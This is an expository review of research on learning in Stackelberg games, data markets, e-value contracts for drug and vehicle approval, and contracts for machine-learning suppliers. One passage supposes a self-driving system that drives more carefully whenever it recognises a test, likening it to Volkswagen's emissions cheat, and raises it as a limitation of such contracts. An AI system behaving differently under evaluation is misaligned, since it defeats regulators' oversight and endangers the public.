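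The hard case is like that of a self-driving car sharing the road with a skilled human driver. When the car changes lanes aggressively, the human swerves and prevents a crash. Judged by the car's outcome, the dangerous manoeuvre is as good as a safe one. Zhao and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise".

In the mathematical version, the leader picks a direction a in a space of d − 1 dimensions and the follower picks a number b between 0 and 1. The shared reward is

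(1 − b)·(θ·a) + b·(1 − Δ).

Here θ is the best direction, which the leader doesn't know, and θ·a measures how close the leader's choice a is to it, with a maximum of 1. The follower can guarantee a reward of 1 − Δ by setting b = 1, and does so whenever the leader's choice would yield less. Nearly every direction then produces the same reward and response, so the leader learns almost nothing until it happens to choose a direction close to θ.

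In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds to bring average regret down to ε. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.01 that is 100 million rounds for d = 10 and 10¹⁸ for d = 20. If the follower let the leader choose b as well, about d²/ε² rounds would be enough, which is 1 million for d = 10 and 4 million for d = 20.

Between these cases, the leader can learn something from the follower's behaviour. Suppose the human driver is heading for a different destination in roughly the same direction. The car can't copy the driver's route, but it can use it to rule out most alternatives. If the two goals are close enough, the number of rounds needed falls from exponential in d to about d²/ε².

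The leader also has to know how to get such hints. In another of the paper's examples, it could learn everything in one round by doing nothing and watching what the follower does. A leader using upper confidence bounds, the method behind much of the work on matching markets, would never try this, because the method picks actions that might turn out to be the best and the leader already knows that doing nothing is not the best action.

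In the hard case, the follower does harm by helping as much as it can in every round. It might do better to let some mistakes show, but Zhao and colleagues leave open how it should decide when to do so. For a car, some of those mistakes would be collisions, so it would be safer to make them in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues also mention language models that adapt to their users' preferences. A user who quietly repairs every bad draft may hide the model's errors in the same way.

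### Misleading a leader who is learning

A follower with different interests may hide information on purpose. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give an example with these payoffs:

| Leader's action | Follower's response | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

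An honest follower always picks response 1, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the leader does. The leader learns that it earns 0.3 from action 1 and 0.2 from action 2, so it settles on action 1. The follower then gets 0.1 a round.

A follower who knows the leader's payoffs can instead answer action 1 with response 2. The follower loses 0.05 each time it does this, but the leader finds that action 1 earns only 0.1 and settles on action 2. The follower then gets 1 a round, ten times as much as before. Its losses from the deception also shrink over time, because the leader tries action 1 less and less often.

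Yu and Chen turned this into a general method. The follower picks the outcome it likes best and answers every other action by the leader with whatever hurts the leader most. If the leader would still prefer another action, the follower aims for its next favourite outcome. In simulated games with five actions for each side and random average payoffs between 0 and 1, a fully informed follower earned about 0.22 more per round than an honest one. A follower that had to learn the leader's payoffs earned about 0.3 more than one that learned its honest best response. A follower that sees only its own rewards can't use this method, and honest best responses remain its best strategy.

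Even an honest follower can mislead the leader by accident. If both learn using ordinary upper confidence bounds, the follower's early mistakes can make a good action look bad, and the leader may avoid that action for so long that the leader's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Yu and Chen prevent this by making the leader explore more.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measured how much damage deception can do. Their leader estimates a follower's private type from noisy observations of its actions. The follower has a manipulation budget C, which limits the total squared distance between its actions and its honest responses over T rounds. For a follower that comes close to making the best use of this budget, the lowest regret a leader can guarantee is of the order of

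max{log T, min{C, T}}.

With no manipulation, regret grows only logarithmically. If the manipulation budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the leader never gets close to the best it could do with full information. The proof relies on the fact that a leader who can tell two types of follower apart will treat them differently, which gives one type a reason to imitate the other.

Manipulation by the follower can sometimes help a given leader. In one example, the leader's learning rule is biased, and the follower's attempt to shift the estimate partly cancels the bias. A small manipulation budget therefore reduces the leader's regret, and only a larger one raises it.

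Much of the research avoids the problem by assuming that followers are myopic, meaning they consider only the current round. According to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), the methods that let a leader learn its best strategy in a reasonable number of rounds rely on this assumption, and a method for followers who look ahead requires them to care less about the future than the leader does.

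Myopia is more plausible when there are many followers and none can do much to change what the leader learns. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this setting in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. In each round, every follower has a private type. The leader knows what followers of each type want but not how common the types are. With 10 followers and three types, there are 59,049 combinations, so learning how often each one occurs would take a very long time.

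The leader doesn't need to learn this, because it only has to estimate how well its own strategies do. Those strategies fall into regions within which each type of follower always responds the same way, and there are far fewer regions than one might expect. If the leader sees the followers' types after each round, its regret grows like √(L·T), where L is the number of its actions, and the number of followers adds only a logarithmic factor. If it sees only their actions, the guarantee is much weaker, and the bound on regret grows steeply with the number of followers or of the leader's actions. The model also assumes that followers don't affect one another, so it doesn't cover drivers who log off together.

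### A market in personal data

In many markets, what the leader offers passes through several hands. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, studied platforms that serve a user and sell the user's data to a third party, such as an advertiser. One of their examples is Mastercard, which sells information about cardholders' transactions. The game has four stages:

1. Each platform decides whether to enter the market and how much random noise it will add to the data before selling them. The noise is its privacy guarantee.
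2. The user decides which platforms to join.
3. The platforms set their prices.
4. The buyer decides whose data to buy.

Write I for the information the buyer obtains, measured by how much the data reduce the average squared error of its estimate of the user's preferences. Each platform's service is worth 1/2 to the user, and serving the user is also worth 1/2 to the platform. The players want to maximise:

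user: 1/2 for each platform joined − α·I,

platform: 1/2 + price received − cost of service,

buyer: β·I − prices paid.

α is the user's concern for privacy, and β is the value of the data to the buyer. Fallah and colleagues call a platform low-cost if its costs are below 1/2, which lets it survive without selling data. They have large retailers and payment companies in mind. High-cost platforms, often smaller firms, need the income from data.

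The authors assume that the user cares enough about privacy to refuse to share data unless platforms add noise to it. All platforms enter if β is high, but only the low-cost ones enter if it is low. The user joins every platform that enters, and the buyer buys from all of them. In both cases the user's net benefit is zero, because a platform that left the user any surplus could add a little less noise, sell better data and still keep the user.

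Competition doesn't change this. With α = 2 and β = 0.6, the paper's formulas give these results for low-cost platforms whose data closely match what the buyer wants to know:

| | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Value of services to the user | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| User's loss of privacy | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| User's net benefit | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the data to the buyer | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Buyer's payments | 0.15 | 0.20 |
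| Buyer's net benefit | 0 | 0.10 |

The second platform helps the buyer because the two sets of data overlap, so each platform can charge only for what its data add to the other's. Total welfare rises with the number of platforms, but the user gets none of the increase, so a designer who looked only at the total would miss the problem. The user also receives no money in this model, unlike the musicians at United Masters.

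When users care less about privacy, this outcome may not hold. With two platforms, α has to be at least about 1.88 for both to settle on their noise levels. Below that, one platform can gain by offering more privacy than the user requires, so that the user leaves the other platform and only one is left to sell the data.

A regulator could ban the sale of data. If all platforms are low-cost, this is the best policy for the user, who keeps every service and loses no privacy. In the example with two platforms, the user's net benefit rises from 0 to 1. But if one of the two is high-cost, a ban drives that platform out and leaves the user with 0.5. A rule requiring a minimum level of noise does better if it keeps both platforms in the market and the loss of privacy below 0.5. This works only if the buyer values the data enough to pay for a noisy version. Otherwise, the high-cost platform stays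 out anyway and a ban is best.

The user does better still if the regulator bans low-cost platforms from selling data and lets high-cost ones sell data with enough noise added. Fallah and colleagues connect this with evidence that the number of new apps fell by half after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. The evidence fits their concern about small firms, but it doesn't test their model. The model has one representative user and one buyer, and it leaves out the possibility that one person's data reveal something about another. The combined policy requires the regulator to know each platform's costs, and a low-cost platform that wants to keep selling data has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

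## Statistical tests for parties who want to pass

A regulator that tests new drugs also moves first. It announces what counts as enough evidence, and companies then decide which drugs are worth a trial. They usually know more about those drugs than the regulator does. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) use a simple example to show that the same test can work well or badly, depending on how much a company stands to earn.

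Suppose a clinical trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and, by chance, 5% of useless ones. If approval brings $100 million in profit, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −$5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company can expect 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = $40 million, so it does. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the regulator approves one useless drug for every 0.8 effective ones, and about 56% of approved drugs are useless.

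Cutting the rate of false approvals to 0.5% would again keep the useless drugs out. But in a trial of the same size with normally distributed results, it would also cut the approval rate for effective drugs from 80% to about 46%.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov had already shown, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), that parties with useless proposals stay away if their chance of approval is below the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. In the example, that threshold is 10% for the less profitable drug and 1% for the other. The rule helps explain why regulators demand such strong evidence. If nobody had anything to gain, it would make sense to adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial, even by a little. On a standard measure of loss, a 5% test would then make sense only if the harm from bad approvals counted 102 times as much as the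 harm from missed good ones. A more believable reason for strict tests is that weaker ones would attract many bad proposals. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, put the right error rate at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that comes before approval.

### A licence to profit

Bates and Jordan's group replaced the pass mark with a menu, as an airline does when it offers several fares. Their *statistical contract* works like this:

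1. The regulator publishes a menu of payoff functions. Each function f sets the most profit a company may make for every possible trial result.
2. The company picks one of them or declines.
3. It pays the cost C of the trial.
4. The trial produces evidence Z.
5. The company may sell the product until its profit reaches f(Z).

The contract is *incentive-aligned* if, for an ineffective product, the average of f(Z) is at most C for every function on the menu. A company that knows its product doesn't work then can't expect to profit from a trial.

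This condition matches an existing statistical concept, the *e-value*, which is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the product is ineffective. If f(Z) averages at most C, then f(Z)/C averages at most 1. A contract is therefore incentive-aligned exactly when every payoff on its menu, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value.

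In the example of the $10 million trial, a licence to earn $1 billion is worth 100 times the cost. If useless drugs pass 5% of the time, their average payoff is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times the cost, so the payoff is not an e-value. With a 1% error rate, the average is 1 and the payoff is an e-value. The payoff can also depend on how good the result is. The regulator might allow $50 million for a good result, which a useless drug has a 10% chance of producing, and $500 million for an excellent one, which it has a 1% chance of producing. The average is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.01 × 50 = 1. When the payoff is an e-value, the company is in effect betting the cost of the trial on its product, at odds no better than fair if the product is useless.

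### What the regulator should offer

Bates and colleagues assume that the regulator does not know what share of products are ineffective, and they look for the menu that does best in the worst case. They prove that a menu achieves this if and only if it is incentive-aligned. If companies can profit from even one kind of ineffective product, such products may make up nearly all applications, and approvals then do more harm than good. If companies cannot profit from any ineffective product, the worst case is that nobody applies, which leaves the public no worse off.

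By this standard, a regulator that never approved anything would also do as well as possible. Bates and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which supports offering the menu of all incentive-aligned contracts. It assumes that the public benefit of an effective product rises linearly with the profit its maker may earn. That is plausible when profit grows because more patients take a drug, but less so when the company raises the price. Even without this assumption, the full menu attracts the most companies with effective products and gives them the largest licences. The menu contains infinitely many contracts, but the regulator doesn't have to list them. A company can propose one, and the regulator checks that it is incentive-aligned.

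A company that chooses its best option from the full menu ends up with a classical *likelihood-ratio test*. Let R be the most profit the market would yield. Asking for R after a certain result uses up part of the company's budget C, in proportion to how likely that result is for an ineffective product. The company's expected gain is proportional to how likely the result is for its own product. It therefore starts with the results for which the second probability is largest relative to the first, and continues until the budget is gone. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that this test is the most powerful for a given false-positive rate, which here is C/R.

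For the drug worth $100 million, the company would choose an error rate of 10%, and an effective drug would pass about 89% of the time if results are normally distributed. For the drug worth $1 billion, it would choose an error rate of 1%, and an effective drug would pass about 56% of the time. The regulator does not need to know R, because the company's own interest leads it to choose the right test.

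Planning for the worst case means approving fewer effective drugs. In one of the paper's comparisons, the market is worth 50 times the cost of the trial, so the aligned test has an error rate of 2%. The conventional 5% test attracts useless drugs but also approves more of the effective ones. For a severe disease, the paper assumes that approving an effective drug does ten times as much good as approving a useless one does harm. Under these assumptions, the 5% test is better for the public unless more than about 96% of candidates are useless. For a mild disease, the break-even point is about 56%. Bates and colleagues have reason to expect the worst case, because drug companies have abandoned a huge number of candidates and could put them into trials if it paid.

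### US drug approval

Bates and colleagues also asked whether a company could profit from testing a placebo under the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA uses a good deal of judgement, so they simplified its practice into three protocols. They assumed that the trials cost $50 million, which is at the low end of the estimates because a bluffing company would prefer small, cheap trials. The last three columns show the company's average gain or loss, in millions of dollars, for three levels of profit:

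| Protocol | Chance that a placebo passes | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two trials, both must succeed | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | +13 |
| Modernised: one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | +450 |
| Accelerated: two trials, one must succeed | 4.94% | −1 | +444 | +4,890 |

Under the standard protocol, a placebo becomes a good investment only if approval brings more than $80 billion, compared with about $1 billion under the accelerated protocol. The accelerated protocol is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial that succeeded and one that didn't.

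The calculation leaves out much of what deters companies from testing drugs they know to be useless. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and a company's reputation may suffer. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of loosening the rules than about how many companies now run such tests.

### Self-driving cars

In his 2025 essay, Jordan imagines an agency that decides which self-driving vehicles may go on sale, and on what terms. It has to rely on statistical tests, since nobody can try a car in every situation. The makers choose which vehicles to submit and know things about those vehicles that the agency doesn't.

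Jordan gives no figures, but the same arithmetic applies. If the tests cost $50 million and the market is worth $5 billion, an unsafe car must have no more than a 1% chance of passing. With a 5% chance, a company that knew its car was unsafe would still gain $200 million on average. The agency could also grant licences by degrees, for example allowing a small fleet after moderately good results and a larger one after excellent results.

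The rule can also be too lenient. For a niche vehicle worth $250 million, C/R is 20%. That does no harm if every maker of an unsafe car knows it is unsafe and doesn't seek approval. But a maker who wrongly believed its car was safe would have a one in five chance of putting it on the road. An agency concerned with safety would need a separate limit on the error rate, whatever the profits.

Jordan writes that such contracts control false negatives as well as false positives, but the theorems set no limit on how often good products fail. In the drug example, 44% of effective billion-dollar drugs would fail the aligned test. Longer tests help a great deal. If a product improves results by 0.2 standard deviations, the e-value typically reaches 50 after about 200 observations and then doubles with every 35 more, so a company with a good product has a strong reason to pay for enough data.

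### Companies that are unsure

The contract assumes that a company knows whether its product works, but drug companies seldom do. The same four authors, who had first released their paper on contracts in 2022, dropped this assumption in a follow-up the next year. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, gave the company only a private belief about its product and returned to a simple pass mark with error rate τ. Their argument is short:

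1. A company runs a trial only if it expects to cover the cost, so it must put its chance of approval at C/R or higher.
2. The chance that its product is both ineffective and approved is at most τ.
3. The chance that an approved product is ineffective is therefore at most τ ÷ (C/R) = τR/C.

If τ equals C/R, this limit is 100%, so it provides no guarantee. In the paper's example, the market is worth 100 times the cost of a trial, and 1% of companies have a drug that is 80% likely to work, while the rest have useless ones. When the error rate is just below 1%, only the companies with promising drugs run trials, and about 3% of approved drugs are useless. At 1%, the other companies run trials too, and the share of approved drugs that are useless rises to about 93%.

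Bates and colleagues suggest an error rate of C/(4R), where C is the cost of the trial and R is the value of the drug if approved. This keeps the share of approved drugs that don't work below 25%. They accept such a high share because society usually loses more when an effective drug fails than when a useless one passes. For a $50 million trial of a drug worth $1 billion, the error rate is 1.25%, so the FDA's standard protocol is 20 times stricter than the rule requires. For a drug worth $100 billion, the protocol is five times too lenient.

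Even if companies' beliefs are wrong, the limit still holds for the industry as a whole, provided that companies don't lose money on average. That is reassuring for an old, profitable industry such as pharmaceuticals, but less so for a new one, where investors may cover losses for years.

### Profit caps and honest data

The FDA does not cap prices or profits, and the menu doesn't work without a cap. A company could say it expected to earn little, choose a lenient test on that basis, and then sell without limit. A regulator that can't impose a cap has to use Tetenov's rule instead and estimate R itself. Either way, it must also know what the trial cost, which companies have a reason to exaggerate.

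The models also assume that the data are genuine. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) argues that a good threshold discourages p-hacking, or hunting for a significant result, as long as data are expensive to collect. If a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion and the error rate is 1%, a second trial of a useless drug costs the company about as much as it can expect to earn from it. But reanalysing the same data costs almost nothing. A company that could choose the best of five independent outcomes would pass about 4.9% of the time and gain $39 million on average. Regulators can prevent this by making companies register their analysis in advance.

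Outright manipulation is harder to stop. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, calls it "arguably impossible to handle" and assumes that someone can verify the experiment. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected official tests and lowered emissions during them. A self-driving system that drove more carefully whenever it recognised a test would defeat an e-value contract in the same way.

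### Menus that reveal more

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025), which Jordan did not co-write, extends the contracts to companies that differ in how likely they think their products are to work. A regulator would like to test promising products more leniently, but every company would call its product promising. Under the paper's solution, the regulator charges more for a lenient test, which is worth the price only to a company that is confident of passing.

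Suppose approval is worth 100, and the regulator wants at most 25% of approved products from each kind of company to be useless. In one of the paper's settings, its formulas give roughly these contracts for two of the possible beliefs:

| Contract | Error rate | Price | Expected profit if the product is 80% likely to be useless | Expected profit if 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.4% | 1.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
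| Lenient | 18% | 29 | −5 | 6 |

Each company does best with the contract meant for it, so its choice reveals what it believes. Shi and colleagues proved that such menus let the regulator test as well as if it knew every company's belief. If it can set both prices and rewards, the menu costs it almost nothing extra. If the market fixes the reward, as it does for drugs, the method works only for companies whose products are doubtful enough to need a fairly strict test. The regulator also must know how likely an effective product is to pass at each error rate.

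Real trials run for months, and a company that watches the results come in may stop when they happen to look good. The original paper allows several rounds, but their number must be fixed in advance. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) removes that restriction by using *e-processes*, running measures of evidence that remain e-values no matter when the company stops.

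Their contracts can also pay out during the trial. For a useless product, the chance that the evidence ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level averages at most r/a. After a $10 million trial fee, the regulator could allow $100 million of profit when the evidence reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100, because a useless product would then earn at most 100/20 + 500/100 = 10 million dollars on average. Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays all its costs at the start, whereas the original version allows for costs in each round.

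Ramdas asked whether a contract can also get a company to report honestly how large an effect it expects. Likelihood-ratio payoffs with no upper limit do not, since a company with an effective product always gains by claiming a larger effect. Understating the noise in the data is worse, because it can make a useless product profitable. If a company claims an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 when the true values are 0 and 1.5, its average payoff is 1.87 times the cost. Ramdas constructed contracts that keep useless products unprofitable and pay the most on average when the company reports the true effect, even if nobody knows how noisy the data are. This assumes that companies care only about their average profit and can collect the whole reward.

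Jordan has also continued this work in two 2026 papers cited by Chugg and colleagues. In one, he, Chugg and Ramdas design contracts for several parties at once. In the other, written with Drew Nguyen and Alireza Fallah, a regulator uses people's future access to testing to influence which projects they submit.

### Buying machine-learning work

A firm that pays a supplier to build a machine-learning model can't see how much data the supplier collected, and it may not know how accurate a model could be. In *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (2023), Ananthakrishnan, Bates, Jordan and colleagues recommend a simple contract that pays a fixed amount per unit of accuracy on the firm's own test data.

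In their model, a supplier who collects n examples produces a classifier with average accuracy

1 − θ − d/nᵖ,

where θ is the lowest error anyone could achieve, d reflects the complexity of the method and p is the speed at which extra data reduce the error. The payment is c × test accuracy, with

c = 1/(β·(p + 1)^((p+1)/p)),

where β is how much the firm values money relative to accuracy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that this contract gives the firm at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what it could get if it knew θ and could see the supplier's effort. The firm does not need to know θ or the cost of an example, provided that both are low enough. A single test example is sufficient, because the supplier cares about its average payment and one example gives the right average. The supplier must not see the test data beforehand.

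Suppose perfect accuracy would be worth $1 million to the firm, each example costs $10, and the error is 5% plus 1/√n. The paper's formulas then give:

| | Full information | Linear contract |
|---|---|---|
| Examples collected | 1,357 | 603 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Supplier's data costs | $13,600 | $6,000 |
| Payment to supplier | $13,600 | $269,000 |
| Firm's net benefit | $909,000 | $640,000 |

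The firm gets 70% of the ideal benefit and a model almost as accurate as the ideal one. But it pays 45 times what the data cost, because the contract also rewards accuracy that takes hardly any effort to reach. A firm with competing suppliers could probably pay much less, but the analysis assumes only one supplier.

With more test data, the firm can do better by paying only if the model reaches a target. The number of test examples needed for this grows only with the logarithm of d, whereas the number needed to train a good model grows much faster, so hiring a supplier can still be worthwhile. If the firm doesn't know how hard the task is, it can offer a menu of targets and payments. A supplier with an easy task must then earn some profit, or it would pretend that the task was hard and do less work.

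When the supplier has to learn what the firm wants over T rounds of linear contracts, the firm's regret grows like T^(3/4). If the firm did the work itself, its regret would grow no faster than T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give 1,000 and 464.
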